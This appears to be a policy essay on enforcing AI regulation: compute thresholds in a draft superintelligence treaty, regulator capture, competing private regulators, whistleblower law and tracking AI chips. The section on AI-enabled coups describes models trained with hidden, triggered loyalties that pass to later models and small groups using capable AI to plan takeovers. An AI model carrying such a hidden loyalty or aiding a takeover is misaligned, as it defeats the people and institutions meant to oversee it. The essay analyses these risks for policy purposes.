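An AI rule can also be a numerical limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An official who allowed a run of 5 × 10²⁴ could not claim that she had weighed the evidence differently, and she would have no power over a critic's run of 10²¹. The limit also resists capture by persuasion, because it applies even if the developer's engineers convince her that their run should go ahead. But she still has to find out how many operations a run used, and a developer could lie about that.

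Such a number goes out of date because compute is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year as developers find better methods. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10 × 10²⁴ operations when the treaty starts, ten times the limit:

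| Years since the start | Operations needed | Does the limit prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Barely |
| 3 | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | No |

By the third year, a developer could train the dangerous model without exceeding the limit. A single invention could bring that date forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

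Lawmakers could write the decline into the rule, so that the limit automatically falls to a third of its value each year, but that would work only while progress kept to the expected pace. The draft treaty relies on a ban on research into better training methods and on a power to act quickly. The head of its technical body could change the limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This expiry date is a good check on corrupt or careless changes, but it also lets either government end a necessary change by not approving it.

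Published criteria leave officials more room for judgement than a numerical threshold does, but still limit it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories. An official could still favour a company by placing its model one level too low, but outsiders could compare her decision with others on the same scale. They can't do that under the US government's current unpublished framework.

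Numerical thresholds and published scales don't protect against capture of the people who write them. Companies reportedly tried to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, and even honest officials are bound by a threshold that is too high. Fixed rules are therefore most useful for questions whose answers change slowly, such as which developers must submit to review, how long a review may take and who hears an appeal. Deciding whether a particular model is dangerous will require judgement for some time yet.

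### Separate duties and protected money

The design of a regulator's agency affects how freely she can exercise that judgement. An agency that must both promote an industry and keep it safe may neglect safety even without pressure from companies, as Carrigan argued about offshore drilling. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely for this reason, giving reactor safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development of nuclear power to another agency.

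The US government's AI testing centre is in the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell their products abroad. Moving the centre out would remove that conflict of interest, but companies could still lobby it or hire its staff. It might also become too cautious, as an agency can when it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products. After Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it, the US approved few new reactors for decades. Critics blame the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though high construction costs would have discouraged building anyway.

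A legislature can also protect an agency's funding from its own later budget decisions. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the central bank, so that banks can't get its funding cut by lobbying Congress each year. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by President Trump, announced that the bureau would not take its next payment. A few months later, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. Protected funding spared the bureau an annual budget fight, but it couldn't stop a director from refusing the money or Congress from changing the law.

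### The Hassabis proposal

AI companies could instead fund an AI regulator, as Hassabis proposed in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He runs Google DeepMind, so the regulator he described would oversee his own company.

He bases the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The AI body would write tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping with biological weapons, and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. A model would count as frontier if it scored above set thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its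 developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Industry money would make it easier for the body Hassabis proposes to hire people who could earn far more at a developer. The president would also find it harder to direct testers against a critic if they did not work for him. The obvious danger is that the industry could capture the body. Hassabis expects it to develop its first tests in consultation with the companies and later to build secret tests of its own. He would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. A coordinated slowdown might prevent a disaster, but Stigler would also have expected an industry to want official approval for its large companies to agree to produce less.

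FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering one. If three AI developers each paid a third of a similar body's $300 million budget, any of them could cut its funding by $100 million by leaving. A compulsory levy would solve this, but only a government can impose one.

FINRA's history shows why the government's role matters. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC, which oversaw FINRA's predecessor, investigated and in 1996 censured it for failing to police its member dealers, who had too much influence over it. The predecessor had to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

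OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to create an AI standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September. OpenAI had confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on a Chinese financial news site.

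The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively call it, would set standards for testing models and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. Developers already choose their auditors under the White House accord, and through the new authority three of those developers would help decide who may be an auditor. The companies have not explained what the authority could do to a developer that ignored it. 李 also reports fears that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers.

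Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block AI releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Developers could not opt out of its oversight, but a president could use this power against a critic, as Anthropic believes the Pentagon did with a different power.

### Regulators that compete

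A government might license several private regulators to avoid depending on any one body. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes such a "regulatory market", an idea Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the result it wants, for example that a model should not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The private regulators work out the technical requirements and tests. Each developer must choose one regulator and obey it, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose methods don't achieve the result.

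The aim is to let elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable while drawing on expertise that governments lack. Hadfield argues that companies and industry-led standards bodies now often decide both the acceptable level of risk and how to meet it. Competition between regulators should also reward those that find cheaper ways to make models safe.

But it could equally reward a regulator that asks for less, which is roughly what happened with credit rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely a bond is to default. US regulators used ratings from certain recognised agencies in rules about what banks and funds could hold, but the companies selling the bonds chose and paid the agencies. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and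 later downgraded 83% of those it had rated that highly that year. More competition doesn't seem to have helped. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained business, the two older ones gave more generous ratings that predicted defaults less well.

Under Hadfield's design, the government would judge private regulators by their results, a safeguard that the rating system lacked. A 2006 law gave the SEC some power over rating agencies but barred it from regulating their methods. Judging results works well when harm is frequent. If one regulator's self-driving cars crash twice as often as another's, the difference will be obvious within months. It works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's have a 1% chance. After ten years, the strict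 regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the lax one still has a 90% chance. The government would probably see no difference between them until a catastrophe had happened.

Secretly planted dangerous models, of the kind Rahman's work suggests, would give the government more evidence of how well regulators perform. The government could also assign developers to regulators at random, as the experiment in Gujarat did with auditors. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a similar change to credit ratings, under which a public board would have assigned a rating agency to each complex new security. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and bond sellers still choose their own agencies. Assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient regulators, but it would also remove the competition for customers that is supposed to drive innovation. The government could restore some of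 that competition by sending more work to the regulators that caught the most planted models.

Hadfield has also proposed a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they trained a model, how they tested it and what risks they know of. Businesses would break the law if they bought an unregistered model, so a single official could not let one onto the market by ignoring it. The register would reduce the ignorance that makes governments depend on companies or overreact to rumours. But suspending a registration would shut a model down across the economy. A president could use that power to settle a grudge as well as to respond to a real emergency, so it would need published grounds and quick access to a court.

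### Governments that no longer need people

All these designs assume that a leader who wants to break the law needs other people's help. The US tax service needed its secret unit in 1969 partly because local offices might have refused to go after activists. In December 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders when their president tried to impose martial law.

In 2025 Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove the restraint that comes from officials being able to refuse unlawful orders. For example, suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is only 8%. If 50 copies of one AI model replace the officials, all the copies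 are likely to make the same choice, so a 5% chance of refusal leaves a 95% chance that the order goes through. Even if models from three independent suppliers had to cooperate, each with a 5% chance of refusing, that chance would be 86%. Real officials influence one another, so 8% is too low, but a large staff is still much harder to win over than a few models.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers:

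- Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to them. A military might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- The head of an AI company could have it build models with a hidden loyalty to him. If those models helped to train later ones, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's systems.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military computers.

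This forecast was about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. Researchers had already trained models that hid a behaviour until a trigger set it off, so hidden loyalties have some experimental basis, but nobody has used one to take over an institution. Armies also buy equipment slowly and test it, though Forethought argues that fear of a rival could rush them. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude makes it more plausible that a government would override a supplier's limits, although that clause kept the limits set by law.

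The remedies are meant to restore the need for several people's consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that outsiders examine models and their training data for hidden loyalties. It also urges developers to share their most capable models with several independent institutions. This would prevent a small group from monopolising a dangerous ability, but would also give thieves more places to steal the models from.

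Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, adds ways to detect abuse. Agencies would keep complete logs of how they use AI, and software would flag suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit secret uses. AI suppliers can't easily monitor for abuse themselves, because government contracts often forbid them to keep the data. Logs are useful only if they reach someone the president can't dismiss, and the president might still classify them or order officials to work outside the logged system.

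Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as a chance to enact protections. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could later remove many of them. They hope that leaders will agree to limits on everyone while it is still unclear who will hold power.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials who might have refused illegal orders, developers could train it to refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue that AI agents, which act with little supervision, should obey the law even when the person instructing them wants them to break it. Otherwise, they warn, people could use agents as henchmen who commit crimes on command without fear of prison. They think the requirement matters most in government.

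A law-following system would refuse to rig a vote count or open fire on a parliament. Cases where the law is unclear are harder. Federal judges disagreed about the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic, so an AI model asked to apply the label in March would have had to guess whether it was lawful. A model that refused whenever a judge might object would be useless to a lawful government, but if it refused only clearly illegal orders, a leader could get it to comply by having his own lawyers declare an order legal.

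The open questions Forethought lists include which laws an AI system should follow and how it should decide that an action probably breaks one. Forethought also suggests a narrower requirement that AI not help undermine the constitutional order. This would cover coups but not quieter abuses, such as a selective tax audit.

A human's refusal is also harder to undo than a model's. The South Korean president could not quickly retrain his commanders, but a government that controls a model's training can train it not to refuse. Law-following AI therefore needs a rule about who may change the model and who must be told about the change. Law-following AI would also make repression more reliable in a country whose laws forbid criticism of the ruling party.

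### Protection for whistleblowers

Most of these protections work only if someone reveals what is going on, as a defector did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. When AI takes over officials' work, it removes people who might have exposed an abuse of power, as well as people who might have refused to take part in it.

California has one of the few laws written for AI workers. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report problems internally. But the protection against punishment covers only employees whose job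 is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover a warning about a model that is dangerous but legal.

The EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would give whistleblower protections to AI workers throughout the United States.

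These measures mostly concern companies. An American intelligence officer who saw colleagues using AI to spy on the president's opponents would find it harder to report them. A 1998 law lets her bring an "urgent concern" to Congress, but she must first go to an inspector general, who passes a credible complaint to the head of the agency. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for weeks, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Forethought wants Congress to let national-security staff talk to lawmakers more freely. The usual argument against this is that Congress would have to protect the real secrets it received.

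### A treaty between rivals

No court or prosecutor can make a powerful state obey a treaty, so the treaty has to rely on the parties' distrust of one another. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. The council acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations before it starts. To get a run improperly approved, a company would have to corrupt inspectors from two rival governments. But either government could also block a harmless run to gain leverage in a trade dispute.

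The council appoints the technical body's director-general for four years and can recall him. If a recall requires both governments to agree, neither could remove him alone. The United States came close to doing that when it had José Bustani removed as head of the chemical weapons organisation, though it needed other members' votes. The draft sets no grounds for dismissal, however, so the director-general would have little protection if both governments found him inconvenient.

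The rules on surprise inspections are the draft's weakest point. Any party can ask for one, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council must agree unanimously, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China one in Xinjiang. The host also has a say in who the inspectors are. Scher and colleagues modelled the rules on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

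The draft makes up for this by relying on intelligence gathering. Each party monitors the others with satellites and other intelligence, and promises not to obstruct their monitoring or hide its activities from it. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. In Iraq, by contrast, American intelligence secretly used UN inspections for its own ends. Sharing the information openly and equally is less likely to cause a scandal between the two main parties, but it is much less attractive to France or India, which would be giving details of their data centres to two foreign intelligence services.

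The draft also cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation, forbids retaliation, and requires the parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Nuclear safeguards have no such protections. These protections would be most useful against a company or a small state. A government running its own secret project could keep the staff and their families from leaving the country.

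### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its system differs from the draft in who must obey and who decides:

| | Nuclear safeguards | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the main limit | States without nuclear weapons | Everyone, including the US and China |
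| Who decides disputes | A board of 35 states, usually by majority | The US and China, which must agree |
| Leaving the treaty | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large AI computers |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, so its inspectors have rarely had to confront the strongest powers over them. The AI draft would be fairer, because the United States and China would accept the limit themselves. But to win their consent, it gives them vetoes, which no state has on the IAEA's board.

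Uranium enrichment is also easier to inspect than AI training. A cloth wiped across a wall can pick up traces of enrichment long after the equipment has gone. A finished training run may leave only a file that fits on a few disks, so AI inspectors would have to monitor the chips during training.

Nuclear safeguards have been better at finding violations than at ending them. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly because of American satellite pictures. The government refused, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. It kept its weapons despite the sanctions that followed. The AI draft is meant to prevent this by requiring a departing state to remove its large computers under supervision, but a state leaving in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse.

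### If the strongest party defects

The draft allows "Protective Actions" in response to a refusal like that, ranging from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres. A party may act on credible evidence, as a last resort, and must publish its reasons. The council reviews the action only afterwards. The United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves, so either could use a false alarm as an excuse to attack a weaker rival.

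The same threat is far less believable against the United States or China. Suppose a secret project is worth 100 to a government if it succeeds, and other states have a 60% chance of discovering and stopping it. A middle-sized country might lose 200 from sanctions, so cheating would leave it 80 worse off on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200). A superpower might lose only 20 from sanctions, so it would gain 28 on average. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% would turn that gain into a loss of 8, which is the best argument for the draft's many overlapping sources of intelligence.

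That calculation assumes that discovery stops the project. If nobody dares to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed superpower, it can finish the project openly, lose the 20 and still be 80 ahead. Its rival's only response might be to leave the treaty and race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

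How tempted leaders are to cheat on the treaty depends mostly on what they believe about superintelligence. If they expect it to escape control and kill everyone, including its makers, they have nothing to gain by winning the race, and the treaty needs little enforcement. But if one government decides it can control what it builds, it could hope to dominate every other country, and inspectors and sanctions probably wouldn't stop it. Scher and colleagues mention a physical alternative, in which each side could permanently shut off the other's AI chips.

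## How much enforcement can control of chip production carry?

Any limit on AI training depends on knowing who has enough chips to break it. Very few companies can make those chips, so inspectors could track each new one from the factory to the data centre where it will run. Chips already sold are much harder to find.

### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia and the other large designers of AI chips have other companies manufacture them. An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto it, and chemical treatment turns the pattern into circuits. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced logic chips, the chips that perform calculations.

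A logic chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that supplies it with data quickly. Three companies make this memory. SK hynix took half of the revenue from it in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Finally, a packaging plant joins the logic and the memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC does this too, and no other company can do it on a similar scale.

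| Stage | Company | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue (rounded) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most |

TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes simpler chips, reached a record 72.5% in the same quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

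Memory and packaging are the best places to count AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that advanced logic chips also go into phones and computers, while high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers used 12% of advanced logic production in 2025 but more than 90% of the memory. An inspector at a logic factory would have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger number of other products.

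### Why a few factories are easier to watch

With so few factories, every government in an agreement could send its own inspectors to all of them. If the whole chain had 30 plants and each needed 40 inspectors, that would take 1,200 people. There are far more data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 powerful AI chips. Teams of 40 at each would take at least 400,000 people.

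Inspectors can also compare one company's records with another's. Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory. The memory makers report delivering 8.4 million stacks to a packaging plant, and the plant reports making a million chips. That leaves 400,000 stacks, enough for another 50,000 chips. Packaging does ruin some stacks, but the plant may instead have made chips it did not report. Inspectors can ask to see the ruined parts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues closes this loophole by treating broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

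An official who took a bribe to ignore those 50,000 chips would need either memory makers in other countries to falsify their deliveries or inspectors from rival governments to accept an implausible amount of scrap.

Even outsiders can make rough estimates of chip production. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter memory sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, which would mean Samsung had overtaken its rival. Bernstein estimated revenue rather than the number of chips, but an agency with access to the factories' own records could make a much better count.

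Having so few companies also makes capture easier. Olson's theory predicts that a few firms with a lot at stake will organise well, and Epoch AI reports that TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned. They would lose heavily from a cap on production, and their home governments would have good reason to argue their case. If negotiators set the cap too high as a result, inspectors checking for missing chips could not correct it.

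### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a limit on computing into three tasks. Governments must keep monitored chips within the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find undeclared chips. The eight proposals they reviewed focused mostly on monitored chips.

They expect enforcement to fail first on hidden chips. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have it switched off, and if they can't track a factory's output, governments can stop production there. But neither remedy works on a data centre that nobody has found.

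About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, by the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

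Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, because the cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings of that size. Below that threshold, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which a program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

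Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on where the limit lies. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, hidden sites of different sizes would reach the 10²⁴ limit in their treaty, or the 10²⁷ limit in two other proposals, in roughly these times:

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
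|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Real training runs lose some time as they spread over more chips, so the large sites would be somewhat slower than the table shows. A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need about three years to exceed the higher limit, but just over a day to exceed the lower one. To enforce the lower limit, governments would need informants, sales records and electricity data to find such sites.

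The higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it protects the public only if models below it are harmless. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because they doubt those models are harmless. Their treaty would require governments to declare any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, although they concede that groups equivalent to fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

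Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that each government carries out its part, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. This omission matters a great deal for honest enforcement, because a government that searches its own territory for hidden data centres may be hiding them itself.

### The treaty's rules on production

If inspectors tracked every new chip, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. The draft treaty therefore has a separate article on production. Its technical body would monitor the factories that make logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly and installation in a declared data centre. Any factory the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

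The 1987 arms control treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile plants for up to thirteen years, and to weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left. Missiles need large vehicles, but AI chips are small and look much like other chips from the outside, so inspectors would have to work inside the factory. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, though designs will change.

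The treaty has stricter rules for selling chipmaking machines than for selling chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another as long as the technical body tracked them, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy either.

Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can make chips for much longer. They worry that a country could join the treaty, build its own chip industry while in good standing, and then withdraw. If its factories could make 500,000 H100 equivalents a year, it would have 100,000 of them about ten weeks after full production resumed. It could then finish a run of 10²⁷ operations four months later, by the figures in the table. Making the country give up its existing computers when it left would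 do little good if it could replace them that fast.

The council could also cap members' yearly production of AI chips at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth. Without a cap, a member could obey every rule and still build up the capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips altogether. If governments also dismantled the existing chips and factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to respond. But everyone would lose the benefits of running existing AI models, and Scher and colleagues judged that loss too great.

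The rule on machines would let China and the United States each block ASML machines meant for the other's factories. Since China has far fewer advanced factories today, the rule would tend to preserve its disadvantage. China's leaders have spent years trying to escape their dependence on foreign chips, so they may see little reason to sign.

### Old chips and falling compute needs

Every month without a tracking system adds to the number of chips that governments would later have to find. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still can't keep up with demand for AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). The company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together, the two increases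 would raise capacity by 69%.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter once many new ones exist, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster that can train a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it holds 1% of the world's chips as if it holds 10%.

Old chips wear out, which helps enforcement, but training also needs less compute each year as methods improve. The threefold yearly drop that Scher and colleagues cite is at the low end of the estimates, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites others of up to sixtyfold. If the drop is threefold and a fifth of the hidden chips fail each year, only about half of them would still work after three years, but each operation would achieve 27 times as much. The hidden stock could then do almost 14 times as much training as at the start. Its capacity would shrink only if methods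 improved by less than 25% a year. Tracking new chips therefore doesn't make the old ones harmless, so Barnett would also restrict some AI research, as the draft treaty does. Enforcing a research ban is very different from counting chips, because ideas don't pass through packaging plants where they can be counted.

Better training methods also shrink the site that inspectors have to find. If training a dangerous model today takes 100,000 chips running for four months, then at the threefold rate 10,000 chips could do the same job in the same time about two years from now. A site with 10,000 chips is near the limit of what satellites can find. At the sixtyfold rate, training would shrink to that size in less than seven months. The gap between these estimates is the largest uncertainty about how long chip control can work.

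Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several distant sites. If that works well enough, no single site would need to be large. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins, but either step would subject more ordinary businesses to inspection.

Barnett expects that some governments would stockpile chips if they saw a global agreement coming, and that armies would resist opening their data centres to foreign inspectors.

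### China's own chips

The supply chain in the table runs mainly through Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, and China is building its own. Deng (2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times (*Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

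Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 chip forward by nine months, while admitting that supply could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). We can infer little from an announced date about how many chips will follow.

Revenue figures for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can also mislead, because they cover every kind of chip and most chips are much simpler than those that train AI. SMIC had 5.4% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). But it has no EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with older equipment, which takes more steps and wastes more of the output.

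Whether China can build its own EUV machines is therefore a crucial question. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that Chinese makers of lithography machines have made no significant progress and lack motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He knows the technology well, but he also has a reason to reassure investors. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but the machine had not yet produced working chips. Turning a prototype into a machine that runs all day in a factory can take years.

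Memory is another obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls largely closed that market. That is enough for 875,000 AI chips at eight stacks per chip, and it shows how much buyers can stockpile when they see a restriction coming. Huawei has since announced its own high-bandwidth memory.

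A complete Chinese supply chain would weaken enforcement even if China joined the treaty and let inspectors in. When a Korean company sells memory to a Taiwanese packaging plant, each keeps records that can expose false reports by the other. If one government had authority over the companies that supply the machines, logic chips, memory and packaging, it could order them all to report the same false numbers. Foreign inspectors would then have to count everything themselves. The same problem would arise if the United States succeeded in moving every stage of production home.

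### How long control of chips could last

Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, expects control over new chip production to outlast control over chips already sold. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, and today's factories are among the most complex ever built. Koopmanschap and Barten also think the supply chain is unlikely to become less concentrated in the next few years. China could prove them wrong, but its companies have so far struggled to make enough chips even for domestic customers.

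Barnett thinks the more urgent danger is that someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model before governments act. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. The model might fill only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch very small groups of chips, and controlling a few factories would help much less.

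Barnett argues that nobody can say in advance when it will be too late, so governments should act early. They could start by tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and paying for research into better monitoring. This is sensible, but an argument from an unknown deadline applies equally well at any date, so governments can't use it to decide how much to give up this year. Export controls already harm the companies and countries they shut out.

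Other researchers doubt that controlling compute is a good basis for policy at all. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so limits on compute are likely to fail. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that governments can't keep powerful AI from spreading and would do better to prepare society to withstand its misuse. Both arguments came before Barnett's paper, and he accepts much of what Hooker says about shrinking compute needs. They disagree mainly about whether compute controls are still worth using as they become less effective.

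How much enforcement control of chip production can carry depends partly on how soon governments would use it. If negotiating an agreement took five years and compute needs fell threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 by the time inspectors arrived. At the sixtyfold rate, one chip would be more than enough after three years. At either rate, Hooker's side of the argument looks much stronger than it would if an agreement were ready now.

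Chips may stay important for longer if the aim is to stop any country from getting far ahead. Better training methods help everyone, so a government with a million chips can still train a more capable model than one with a thousand. Inspectors might still detect a large build-up of chips by one of the main powers, even if they could no longer keep a particular dangerous skill out of reach.

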